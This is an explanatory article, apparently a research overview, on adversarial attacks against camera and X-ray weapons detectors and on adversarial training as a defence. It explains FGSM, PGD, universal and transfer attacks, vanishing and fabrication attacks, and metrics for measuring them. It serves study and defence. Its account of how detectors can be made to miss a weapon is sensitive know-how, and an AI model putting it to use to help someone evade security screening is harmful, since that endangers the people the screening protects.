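# Adversarial attacks on image-based weapons detection, and adversarial training as a defence

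## How image-based weapons detection works and what an adversarial example is

Image-based weapons detection uses software to find guns, knives and other weapons in pictures, chiefly video from security cameras and X-ray scans of baggage. Current systems mostly rely on neural networks, programs that learn to recognise weapons from thousands of labelled pictures. Carefully computed changes to a picture, or to the scene in front of the camera, can make the network miss a weapon in plain view or report one that isn't there. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a model get it wrong. Adversarial training is a defence in which developers add such examples to the network's training data.

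The evidence on these attacks concerns only images. Walk-through gates that detect metal with magnetic fields and screening systems that use radio waves measure different physical signals, so experiments on images do not show how easily anyone could fool them. *Comparing the Top AI Weapons Detection Providers*, from the vendor Omnilert, also distinguishes camera systems from metal detection, which works only at doorways, and from acoustic sensors that detect gunfire.

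### From camera frame to alarm

One operator in a monitoring centre may watch dozens of video streams, and attention drops after a fairly short time. In *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, Dumitru and Spînu (2026) give this as the reason for automating the work. Their system, whose code they published, is a convenient example of the whole detection process.

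The software shrinks each camera frame to 640 by 640 pixels and passes it to an object detector, a model that outputs boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Videos* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2025) describes its detector, which belongs to the YOLO family ("You Only Look Once") and processes the frame in a single pass. The detector divides the frame into a grid, and each cell proposes boxes for objects whose centre falls inside it. The version used in the paper has three grids, of 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 cells (8,400 in total), so that it can detect objects of different sizes. Most of the proposed boxes score close to zero, but a real gun usually produces several overlapping boxes with high scores.

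A step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. The software keeps the box with the highest score, deletes any other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. (Some newer detectors, YOLOv10 among them, do without the step.)

The system then discards any box that scores below a confidence threshold, which Dumitru and Spînu set at 0.7 for weapons. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed guns. To hide a gun, an attacker only has to lower its score below the threshold, not to zero. A gun that normally scores 0.75 disappears from the output once its score falls to 0.69.

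Their system also waits until a detection has persisted over several consecutive frames before raising an alarm. They tested this on fire and smoke, where it cut false alarms from 13 of 25 harmless clips to 1 of 25, while the system still caught 23 of 24 real fires. The results may differ for weapons. The rule makes it harder for an attacker to trigger a false alarm, because a phantom gun has to last for several frames, but an attacker may be able to hide a real gun just by interrupting the sequence.

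Finally, a person reviews the alert. ZeroEyes, a company that sells gun detection for existing security cameras, sends each alert to its own analysts, who can verify it in as little as three to five seconds. According to ZeroEyes (2026), the analyst checks whether the object is a real firearm, how the person is behaving and who else is at risk, and then the analysts' centre contacts 911 and the staff on site. The company says it tunes the software to prioritise catching guns and leaves the analysts to filter out false positives. This review protects well against false positives but not against missed guns, because a gun that the detector misses generates no alert.

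### Why a detector fails differently from a classifier

A classifier gives a whole image, or a cropped part of it, one label. Das and colleagues used a video classifier to label each clip "Gun" or "No-Gun", then ran their detector only on the "Gun" clips to find the weapon's position. On staged videos, this raised average precision from 0.81 to as much as 0.86. (Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of guns found with the share of boxes that are right.) The gain came from clips without guns, in which the detector alone had drawn false boxes. But one of the classifiers they tried wrongly labelled 6 of 54 gun clips "No-Gun", so the detector never ran on those.

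A classifier can fail only by giving the wrong label. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* that a detector can also miss the object or put the box in the wrong place. In weapons detection, some of these errors matter much more than others, since a box slightly off the gun still raises the alarm.

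To hide a gun from a detector, an attacker has to push the scores of all the candidate boxes that cover it below the threshold. If only the best box's score drops, non-maximum suppression keeps the next best. To make the detector report a gun that isn't there, the attacker needs only one box above the threshold. Research on adversarial robustness has concentrated on classifiers, and Winter and colleagues describe progress on detectors as far more limited. Applying results about classifiers to a gun detector therefore requires care.

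### Why guns are hard to find even without an attacker

*CCTV-Gun* (Yellapragada, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark of 7,767 annotated security-camera images from three sources. The Monash Gun Dataset and the US Real-time Gun Detection dataset (USRT), filmed during a mock attack, contain staged scenes. The third source is frames from real robberies and shootings in the UCF Crime collection. The team trained five detectors and scored them on handguns and on people. A predicted box counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box was at least half the total area the two boxes covered. The ranges below show the lowest and highest average precision among the five detectors, on a scale of 0 to 100.

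| Footage | Frame size | Average handgun size, pixels | Handguns | People | Handguns, after training only on the other two sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monash (staged) | 512 × 512 | 25 | 87–92 | 94–97 | 48–61 |
| USRT (staged) | 1920 × 1080 | 47 | 37–49 | 80–86 | 16–27 |
| UCF (real crimes) | 320 × 240 | 16 | 43–57 | 87–90 | 4–12 |

On the real crime footage, the detectors found people well but handguns poorly. The guns are tiny, and the hand holding one often covers all but the barrel, which at this resolution is a thin rectangle with no texture. Scores on the staged USRT images were just as low, so the use of real footage doesn't fully explain the problem. The team suggests the USRT scores were low because only a third of the images contain a handgun, people in them carry knives and torches, and the annotators treated shotguns and rifles as background.

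The last column matters most to anyone buying such a system. It shows that a detector nearly failed on footage of real crimes when it had not been trained on footage of that kind. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but a detector installed in a school will always start with footage from cameras it was not trained on.

Shrinking the frame to fit the detector removes some of the benefit of a high-resolution camera. A frame 1,920 pixels wide shrinks to a third of its width for a 640-pixel detector, so a 47-pixel handgun becomes about 16 pixels. As a rule of thumb, ZeroEyes tells customers that the gun should fill at least 0.1% of the frame. In a 1920 × 1080 image, that is roughly a square of 46 pixels a side, close to the average handgun in the USRT images. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (Maligireddy, Parla and colleagues, 2025)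 reports that a small baseline model also did worse on small objects, with an average precision of 0.15, compared with 0.41 overall (the printed output gives 0.21 and 0.43). The same model mistook an infrared thermometer and a mobile phone for guns.

Such lookalikes are a standard problem, and Dumitru and Spînu dealt with them in the training data. Their 14,336 images include some 2,000 unlabelled phones, wallets, banknotes and bank cards, so that training penalises the detector whenever it reports one as a weapon. On 2,191 test images, the detector found 90.2% of the weapons, and 94.3% of its detections were correct. Those are good figures, but about four-fifths of the test images contained a weapon, whereas almost no images from a school corridor would.

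Judging by vendors' own numbers, real guns appear in very few of the images that detectors analyse. According to Intel's *Automated Optical AI Firearm Detection*, ZeroEyes' software analyses over three billion images a day, and the company counts a little over 1,000 verified dispatches for actual weapons in total. If the software wrongly flagged one image in a million, it would produce 3,000 false alerts a day. Because real guns are so rare, most alerts from even a very accurate detector are false, which is why a human reviews them.

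This rarity also limits the training data. Das and colleagues had only 100 clips of real incident footage, 50 with guns and 50 without. The range of weapons is also narrow. *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026) describes public datasets as mostly firearms and knives in scenes from outside India, and adds iron, wooden and plastic rods to reach a combined set of 7,959 images.

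### What changes in an X-ray scanner

A camera records light that bounces off surfaces. A baggage scanner records what is left of an X-ray beam after it has passed through everything in its way. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *X-Adv*, a study of attacks on baggage scanners, give the rule for a single object:

I = I₀ · exp(−μx)

Here I₀ is the intensity of the beam on entry, I is the intensity that reaches the sensor, x is the thickness of the object, and μ is a coefficient that depends on the density and atomic composition of its material. When several objects lie in the beam's path, their μx terms add up, so one pixel can combine the absorption of a knife, the laptop above it and the shoe below it. The colours on the operator's screen are artificial. The scanner measures absorption at more than one beam energy, looks up the likely material and colours it accordingly, typically orange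 for organic matter and blue for dense metal (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2024, *BGM*).

A printed pattern that might fool a camera-based detector therefore has almost no effect here, because a film of ink barely changes μx. Only shape and material show up in the scan, so an attacker has to work with those.

Prohibited items are hard to detect in X-ray scans even when nobody is attacking the system. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (Cani, Diou and colleagues, 2025) lists weak texture, poor contrast, tightly packed objects and differences between scanner models as difficulties. Prohibited items are also rare. SIXray, a public collection, has 1,059,231 scans, of which only 0.85%, or about 9,000, contain one. Human operators still do most of the inspection.

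### The vocabulary of attack

Researchers describe an attack by its threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker knows, wants and can change. The terms below come from general research on object detection and apply unchanged to weapon detectors.

Attacks are classified by what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its learned parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see inside the model, but can send it images and observe its outputs, or build the attack on a substitute model and hope it also works on the real one, an effect called transfer. Winter and colleagues use "grey-box" for cases in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. Most commercial surveillance products are closed, so attacks on them would probably be black-box. A system built from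 published code and public datasets is more exposed, because an attacker can train a close copy.

A digital attack alters the image file or video stream, so it requires access to the data between the lens and the detector. A physical attack alters the scene, for instance with a printed patch, a patterned shirt or an extra object in a bag, and has to keep working as distance, angle and lighting vary.

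For digital attacks the usual limit is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), the largest change the attacker may make to any one pixel. Winter and colleagues state the attacker's problem as

maximise L(x + δ, θ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where x is the image, δ the change, y the correct answer, θ the model's parameters and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The condition on the right means that no entry of δ may exceed ε. With pixel values from 0 to 255 and ε = 8, a pixel of value 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128, which a person would hardly notice. Finding a δ that does damage within so small a margin is a matter of calculus on the network itself. A patch or an object breaks this limit, because it changes a few pixels by any amount, so researchers restrict its area instead. The metal pieces in *X-Adv* take up 1.78% of the scan.

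An attacker may want the detector to miss an object that is present (a vanishing attack), report an object that is absent (a fabrication attack), or find an object but give it the wrong class (a mislabelling attack). Some fabrication attacks target non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes, for example by shrinking the boxes until they no longer overlap and none is removed as a duplicate. The large number of remaining boxes can also slow the system down.

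### At a school entrance and at a baggage scanner

Suppose a man walks up to a school with a rifle in his hands. If a vanishing attack works, no box passes the threshold, so no analyst receives a picture and the school gets no early warning from the system. Hiding the gun in a bag is an easier way to get it past the camera, since ZeroEyes states that its software does not detect concealed or holstered weapons. The attack therefore helps only someone who means to carry the gun openly and wants the extra time.

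In a fabrication attack at the same entrance, a harmless object or a pattern on a jacket sets off an alert. If the analyst rejects it, he or she loses a few seconds, though many such alerts at once could delay a real one. If the analyst accepts it, armed police arrive at a school where there is no gun, just as after an ordinary false alarm. Mislabelling hardly arises with a detector like Dumitru and Spînu's, which has a single class, "weapon", and treats everything else as background.

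Hiding a weapon inside a bag does not help at a baggage scanner, because the beam passes through the bag, so an attacker has a stronger reason to fool the software. But the operator normally has the whole scan on the screen and can still see a pistol that the software has not marked with a box. A vanishing attack therefore removes an aid to the operator. It removes the inspection itself only where staff open or examine only the bags that the software flags. A fabrication attack causes a needless hand search, and a queue if it happens often.

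Scanners that distinguish many classes can mislabel one item as another. In their main experiments in *X-Adv*, Liu and colleagues count any wrong label as a success, and they treat making the item disappear into the background as a separate, harder goal. By the looser standard, an attack succeeds if the detector labels a pistol as a knife, although security staff would still stop the bag.

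## How a small perturbation is computed and why it works

An attacker wants the change δ that raises the loss L(x + δ, θ, y) the most while moving no pixel value by more than ε. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours contains 150,528 numbers, so even if each could only go up or down by ε, there would be 2^150,528 candidates, too many to try. The attacker uses the gradient instead, which is a list of how fast the loss rises as each number in the image increases.

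Training uses gradients to adjust the parameters θ so that the loss on a fixed set of images falls. A white-box attacker instead holds θ fixed and uses gradients to change the image so that the loss rises. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in training, also gives the attacker the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel in one pass.

The experiments below tested general image-recognition models, mostly classifiers of handwritten digits and everyday photographs, not weapon detectors. The mathematics also applies to weapon detectors because it requires only a model with gradients, but the success rates may differ.

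### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a very cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It treats the loss near the image as a flat slope:

L(x + δ, θ, y) ≈ L(x, θ, y) + δ · ∇ₓL

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient with respect to the image, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Each pixel value now contributes separately, so the attacker can choose the best change for each one on its own. The total is largest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction that its gradient entry indicates:

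δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The attack uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so a pixel with little influence on the loss moves as far as one with a lot. The budget limits each pixel separately, so moving one pixel further doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) works out how the attack changes under other limits on δ. If the limit applies to the overall length of δ (the square root of the summed squares), the best δ is proportional to the gradient, so more influential pixels change more. If it applies to the sum of the absolute changes, the attacker changes only the few most influential pixels, and the result looks like scattered specks.

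Goodfellow and colleagues tested the one-step attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25. One of their neural networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can easily see a change of a quarter of the full pixel range, but they can still read the digits. Photographs may need a much smaller change. In the best-known demonstration, they used ε = 0.007 to change the label that GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier of the time, gave to one photograph. This is roughly the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

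### A linear gun score

A simple made-up classifier shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose it multiplies each of the 150,528 input values (scaled from 0 to 1) by a weight, adds up the results to get a "gun" score, and reports a gun whenever the score is above zero. The weights have an average absolute size m of 0.001. The attacker may change each value by 2/255, which is two brightness levels out of 255.

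To lower the score, the attacker reduces every value that has a positive weight and increases every value that has a negative one. Each change pushes the score the same way, so with n inputs the total shift is

ε × m × n = 0.00784 × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 1.18

(ignoring pixels that are already fully black or white). A picture that scored +1.0 now scores −0.18, and the classifier no longer reports the gun. A limit of one brightness level would have lowered the score by only 0.59, which is not enough to make it negative.

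Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down. The average effect is zero, because the pushes mostly cancel out. What typically remains grows only with the square root of n. If the weights are all about the same size, it is

ε × m × √n = 0.00784 × 0.001 × 388 ≈ 0.003

and the score stays at about 1.0. Both alterations move every value by two levels, but the aligned one has nearly 400 times the effect. A detector that copes well with grainy footage may therefore still fail under attack.

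For a linear model like this, FGSM is the exact solution. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

The formula also shows why images are so vulnerable, since tiny changes to many values add up. A 640 by 640 frame has 1,228,800 values, and with the same average weight the score would shift by 9.6. This exaggerates the danger of high resolution, because a model with eight times as many inputs would probably have smaller weights.

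### Repeating the step

A deep network's gradient changes as the image changes, so one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient before each. In the form given by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the update rule is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, θ, y)) )

where xᵗ is the image after t steps, α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the allowed range. With a per-pixel budget, projection just means clipping. Any value that has drifted more than ε from the original goes back to the nearest permitted value.

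With a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, a pixel that starts at 120 reaches 128 after four upward steps. A fifth step would take it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient for that pixel then changes sign, the sixth step lowers it to 126. FGSM would have moved the pixel straight to 128 and left it there.

The attack usually begins at a random point within the budget, and an attacker can run it from several starting points and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts for each of several images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The runs ended at points far apart, but for any given image and network they reached very similar losses. They concluded that an attack using only gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD, which is why PGD became a standard test and a standard ingredient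 of adversarial training. They also accepted that their search could have missed a few isolated, much more damaging perturbations, so a failed PGD attack on an image is evidence of robustness but doesn't prove it.

### Where the linear picture stops

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the linear calculation also explains why deep networks are vulnerable. Engineers build these networks largely from near-linear parts because that makes them easier to train. The most common part, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network of ReLUs divides the space of possible images into regions. Within each region it behaves exactly like a linear model, but the weights of that model change from one region to the next. The argument is sound if an image and its altered version lie in the same region, or if the weights change little between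 them.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested whether an FGSM perturbation stays within one linear region, where the network's output is a linear function of the image. Their algorithm finds every border between regions along a straight line between two images. They applied it to small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, following the line from an image to an FGSM version that the network misclassified. The line crossed many regions. In one comparison, the median FGSM line for normally trained networks crossed 1.36 times as many regions per unit of length as a line in a random direction. The gradients along the FGSM line differed from the gradient at the starting image by more than 250% on average.

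This rules out the strict version of the linear explanation, at least for these small networks, because the slope at the original image badly predicts how much the loss will rise. The attack still worked in these cases because it only needs the loss to rise far enough. The gradient at the original image becomes a worse guide as the perturbation budget grows. Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that pointed partly against it, which is a good reason to recompute the gradient at every step.

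Another finding in the same study fits poorly with the linear explanation. The same change in an image crossed up to five times fewer regions in networks trained to resist attacks, so these networks were *more* linear near the images. If too much linearity made networks vulnerable, one would expect the resistant networks to be less linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether the greater linearity causes the robustness or results from it.

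Steepness probably matters more than linearity. The made-up gun score is vulnerable because its many weights add up to a steep slope, and a linear function with almost no slope would barely change under the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues make the related point that a purely linear model can't be flat around every training image and still give different images different labels. A deep network can do both, but ordinary training doesn't require it to be flat around the training images.

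### Predictive but fragile features

The linear calculation explains how small changes add up, but not why a trained network has so many weights that an attacker can exploit. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the network has them because they help it classify ordinary images.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With y = +1 for one class and −1 for the other, a feature is useful if

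E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

where E is the average over all images. In words, the feature tends to have the same sign as the correct label. It is robustly useful if this still holds after the attacker has done the worst that the budget allows:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A feature is useful but non-robust if it predicts the label on ordinary images and an attacker can reverse it with a small change.

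A numerical example, simplified from a model in the same paper, shows why an accurate classifier can depend on such features. Suppose two independent measurements separate pictures with guns from pictures without. Measurement A averages +1 with a gun and −1 without, and its values typically scatter by 1. Measurement B averages +0.1 and −0.1 and scatters by 0.1. The two are equally informative, so the best classifier gives them equal influence, which requires a weight of 1 on A and 10 on B. A typical gun picture scores 1 × 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2. An attacker who can shift each measurement by 0.2 reduces A to 0.8 and B to −0.1. The score drops to 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and the picture is classified as having no gun. Almost all of the drop comes from B, even though using B makes the classifier more accurate on unaltered pictures.

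To find out whether real image collections contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues picked a new class for each training image. They computed a small perturbation that made an ordinary network assign the image to that class, then changed the label to match. To a person, all the resulting images look mislabelled, with pictures of dogs labelled "cat". The researchers trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

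| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most convincing because every dog in that training set received the same wrong label, so a network that had learned from the visible shapes would have consistently mislabelled the test images. The network must have learned from the perturbations instead, and what it learned from them also worked on normal photographs.

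The team also rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an attack-resistant network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network, so the vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method.

According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), several research groups published critical responses to this result in the journal *Distill* but ended up replicating and extending it. Even so, fragile features are probably not the whole explanation. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite adversarial examples, built by the researcher Preetum Nakkiran, that don't use such features. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues argue that these exploit a separate kind of weakness and that robustness tests should count the two kinds separately.

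Another possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and a change to one disturbs others. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, see no consensus on the mechanism and suggest that superposition may be the main cause. In toy models, they found that changing superposition changed robustness, and that changing robustness changed superposition. In ResNet18, a real though fairly small image classifier, they showed only that training for robustness changes superposition, which is weaker evidence about the cause. This explanation may be compatible with the others. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) offers a theory in which training on attacked images makes a network drop its non-robust features, which reduces the overlap.

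*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) proposes another cause, that the set of images a network treats as one concept has far too many dimensions. It also describes an older idea from Tanay and Griffin (2016), that the boundary between two classes tilts until it runs very close to the images along directions in which they vary little, such as measurement B in the example above.

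If gun detectors rely on fragile features as these classifiers do, developers can't remove the weakness just by making the detector more accurate on ordinary footage, because some of that accuracy may come from those features.

### Which loss an attack on a detector targets

A detector has several outputs for each candidate box, and Winter and colleagues divide its loss into three parts to match.

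The objectness loss covers all candidate boxes, including those on empty background:

L_obj = −Σ [ o · log ô + (1 − o) · log(1 − ô) ]

where o is 1 if the box really contains an object and 0 if not, and ô is the detector's score for that question. The classification loss covers only the boxes that correspond to real objects, and for each it adds −log p̂, where p̂ is the probability that the detector gives to the correct class. The localisation loss covers the same boxes and grows with the error in each box's centre, width and height.

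The part of the loss an attacker uses depends on the attack. A vanishing attack raises the objectness loss on the boxes that cover the gun. For these boxes o = 1, so the loss is −log ô, and raising it pushes the score ô towards zero. Many older YOLO detectors multiply objectness by class probability to get the final confidence, so lowering the class probability also works. Some newer detectors have no objectness score, so the class score is the only target. A fabrication attack raises the objectness loss on background boxes, where the loss is −log(1 − ô), and this pushes ô up. The false object also needs a high probability for the weapon class.

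For a mislabelling attack, the attacker works on the classification loss and usually wants a particular wrong answer. Winter and colleagues write this as

maximise L(x + δ, θ, y) − L(x + δ, θ, y_target)

which moves the prediction away from the true class and towards the chosen one. Attacks on the localisation loss shift or resize the boxes. One attack in their survey, ShiftAttack, does nothing else.

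An attacker who maximises the total loss gets a mixture of missing, invented and mislabelled objects, which Winter and colleagues call a random output attack. To get a specific result, the attacker has to choose which boxes and which part of the loss to work on, but the rest of the calculation can stay the same. The TOG family of attacks in the survey can produce either the mixture or any one of the three errors alone.

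The training loss is also an imperfect measure of whether the detector misses a gun. Suppose two boxes cover a gun, each with an objectness score of 0.75, and either is enough to raise the alarm. Lowering both scores to 0.05 hides the gun and gives a total loss of about 6.0. Lowering one to 0.001 and leaving the other alone gives a higher loss, about 7.2, but the detector still reports the gun. An attack that maximises this loss can therefore fail to hide the gun. A better objective for the attacker is to minimise the highest score among the boxes that cover the gun.

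Non-maximum suppression and the confidence threshold are all-or-nothing steps with no useful gradient, so attackers usually compute the perturbation from the candidate boxes that the detector produces before either step.

### One perturbation for many images

In the linear gun score, the best change depends only on the signs of the weights and not on the picture. The same pattern lowers the score of every picture by 1.18. A deep network has no single list of weights, so there is no obvious reason why one pattern should work on many different images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found that it can. They look for a single pattern v that stays within the budget and changes the label of at least a chosen share r of all images:

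‖v‖ ≤ ε and P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ r

where k(x) is the label that the classifier gives to image x.

The algorithm starts with an empty pattern and goes through a sample of images one at a time. If an image keeps its label when the current pattern is added, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that would alter the label, adds it to the pattern and brings the pattern back within the size limit. It goes through the sample repeatedly until the pattern changes the labels of the chosen share of images.

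With a budget of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, patterns computed from 10,000 photographs changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 other photographs, depending on which of six classifiers was attacked. For one classifier, a pattern computed from only 500 photographs changed the labels of more than 30%. These classifiers are about a decade old or more. The test also counted any change of label among 1,000 classes as a success, which is easier to achieve than making a detector miss a gun.

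For each photograph, the team computed the shortest path to the boundary where the label changes. Most of these paths lay close to a small set of shared directions, which is why a single pattern can change the labels of many photographs. A random pattern built from 100 of those directions made the model mislabel 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a completely random pattern of the same length. In a linear model with two classes, all the paths are parallel, so one pattern works on every image.

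Someone attacking a video stream could compute such a pattern once and add it to every frame. Winter and colleagues also list universal attacks on object detectors, some to hide objects and some to make the detector report objects that aren't there. They say these are generally less effective than perturbations computed for each image, and that the attacker usually needs sample images similar to those under attack.

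### Why an attack on one model works on another

An attacker who can't see inside the target can compute the perturbation on a substitute, or surrogate, model. Demontis and colleagues derived how much of the effect carries over. If both models are roughly linear near the image and the budget limits the overall length of the perturbation, then

increase in the target's loss ≈ ε × ‖∇L_target‖ × cos φ

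where φ is the angle between the gradients of the two models at that image. A white-box attacker has the target's own gradient, so cos φ is 1. If the surrogate's gradient gives a cosine of 0.2, the attack does a fifth of the damage. If the gradients are at right angles, it does none to speak of.

One factor in the formula, the steepness of the target's loss around the image, depends only on the target. The steeper the loss, the more vulnerable the target is to attacks from any source. The angle depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target.

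For the linear gun score, suppose the target's weights are all about the same size, and the surrogate's weights have the same sign as the target's for a share p of the inputs. The changes with the wrong sign cancel some of those with the right sign, so the score moves by 1.18 × (2p − 1). To bring the score from +1.0 to zero, the surrogate would have to match about 92% of the signs. With a budget four times as large, 8/255, it would have to match only about 61%. An attacker can therefore make up for a poor surrogate with a larger, more visible perturbation.

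Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, the stability of the surrogate. If retraining it on a different sample of similar data would change its loss a lot, the attack may exploit a quirk that the target doesn't share. Simpler surrogates tend to be more stable, so they usually make better substitutes. An attack is also more likely to transfer if it pushes the surrogate into a confident mistake instead of stopping as soon as the label changes, because the extra margin allows for differences between the models. The researchers' experiments on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces supported the theory. In the digit experiments, they trained the two models on separate sets of 5,900 images, and the attacker never queried the target.

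The work on fragile features suggests why separately trained models would have similar gradients. If the features are present in the data, different networks trained on similar data will tend to learn the same ones. To check this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five other types of network on the wrongly labelled images described above, which were produced by attacking a network called ResNet-50. The types that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

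The universal patterns also transferred, but unevenly. Patterns computed for one classifier changed between 39% and 74% of the labels given by another. They transferred well between closely related designs, with a pattern made for VGG-16 fooling VGG-19 on 73% of images. A pattern made for GoogLeNet fooled VGG-16 on only 39%.

Winter and colleagues found that modern attacks on object detectors transfer poorly to detectors based on transformers, a newer network design than the convolutional networks on which researchers developed many of the attacks. Poorly aligned gradients would produce this result, though other differences between the designs could also contribute. Attacks should transfer well from a close copy trained on the same public gun datasets as the target, because the two models' gradients are probably well aligned. This prediction is based on experiments with classifiers, not gun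 detectors.

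## How a detector's susceptibility is measured

Take a made-up test of 200 images, each with one gun in it. A detector finds the gun in 180 of the original images. After a vanishing attack on all 200, it still finds 60 of those 180 guns and none of the 20 that it had missed before. Researchers could sum up this one test in at least three ways:

attack success rate = guns hidden by the attack ÷ guns found before it = 120 ÷ 180 ≈ 67%

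miss rate = guns missed under attack ÷ all guns = 140 ÷ 200 = 70%

fall in recall (the share of guns found) = 90% − 30% = 60 percentage points

The first of these depends on what the researchers divide by. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar target recognition, divides by the number of items that the model classified correctly before the attack, which gives 67% here. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks, divides by all adversarial examples, which gives 70% if the 20 guns that the detector missed before the attack count as successes, and 60% if they don't. *AdvScene* (2026) adds a measure called attack gain, which separates the failures that a printed patch causes from those that a difficult view would have caused anyway. In the example, simply subtracting the clean miss rate from the miss rate under attack gives 60 percentage points, the same as the fall in recall.

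All three figures change with the confidence threshold. The table continues the made-up example and adds the number of false alarms on unaltered images without guns.

| Threshold | Guns found, clean | Guns found, attacked | Attack success rate | Miss rate | Fall in recall | False alarms per 10,000 harmless images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 190 | 110 | 42% | 45% | 40 points | 100 |
| 0.7 | 180 | 60 | 67% | 70% | 60 points | 10 |
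| 0.9 | 120 | 12 | 90% | 94% | 54 points | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.9, the detector misses almost every gun under attack, but its recall falls by less than at 0.7 because it had already missed 80 guns in the clean images. The fall in recall can therefore make a poor detector look robust. The attack success rate measures how well the attack works, but it excludes guns that the detector missed before the attack. Of the three measures, only the miss rate counts all the guns that the detector fails to find.

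None of the experiments below used a weapon detector. The definitions apply to weapon detectors unchanged, but the measured values may not.

### Robust accuracy and average precision

The usual measure for a classifier is robust accuracy, which *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) defines as the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under any change of size ε or less. Researchers estimate it by running an attack and counting the images on which the attack fails. The result is an upper bound, because a failed attack doesn't prove robustness. In *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence for image classifiers, accuracy under PGD fell only from 76% at ε = 2/255 to 59% at ε = 20/255. But that attack didn't take the defence into account, so the researchers treat these figures as an upper bound and test adaptive attacks separately.

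Robust accuracy also counts missed guns and false alarms as the same kind of error. If one image in a million shows a gun, a classifier that always outputs "no gun" has a robust accuracy of 99.9999% at any perturbation budget.

For object detectors, most studies report the fall in mean average precision (mAP). To compute average precision for one class, software sorts all the predicted boxes by confidence and goes down the list. After each box it works out the precision P (the share of boxes so far that are right) and the recall R, and then adds up

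AP = Σ (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) × Pᵢ

where i is the position in the list. Suppose there are two guns and three boxes, which in order of confidence are right, wrong and right. The first box brings recall to 1/2 at a precision of 1, and the third brings it to 1 at a precision of 2/3. The average precision is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2/3 ≈ 0.83. The mAP is the mean of this figure over all classes.

Only the order of the scores matters in this calculation, so mAP can stay the same while the system fails completely. Suppose every gun scores 0.75 and every false box scores below 0.6. An attack that lowers all the gun scores to 0.69 leaves the order and the average precision unchanged, but a system with a threshold of 0.7 now misses every gun. Similarly, if every real gun scores 0.9 and a fabrication attack adds a phantom gun with a score of 0.8 to every harmless image, the average precision is still perfect, but every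 harmless image raises a false alarm.

The reported fall can also be ambiguous, because studies may give it in percentage points or as a percentage of the clean score. Winter and colleagues mostly use the latter. One attack in their benchmark cut the YOLOv3 detector's mAP from 75.8% to 19.3%, a fall of 56.5 percentage points, or 74.5% of the clean score.

### What counts as a success

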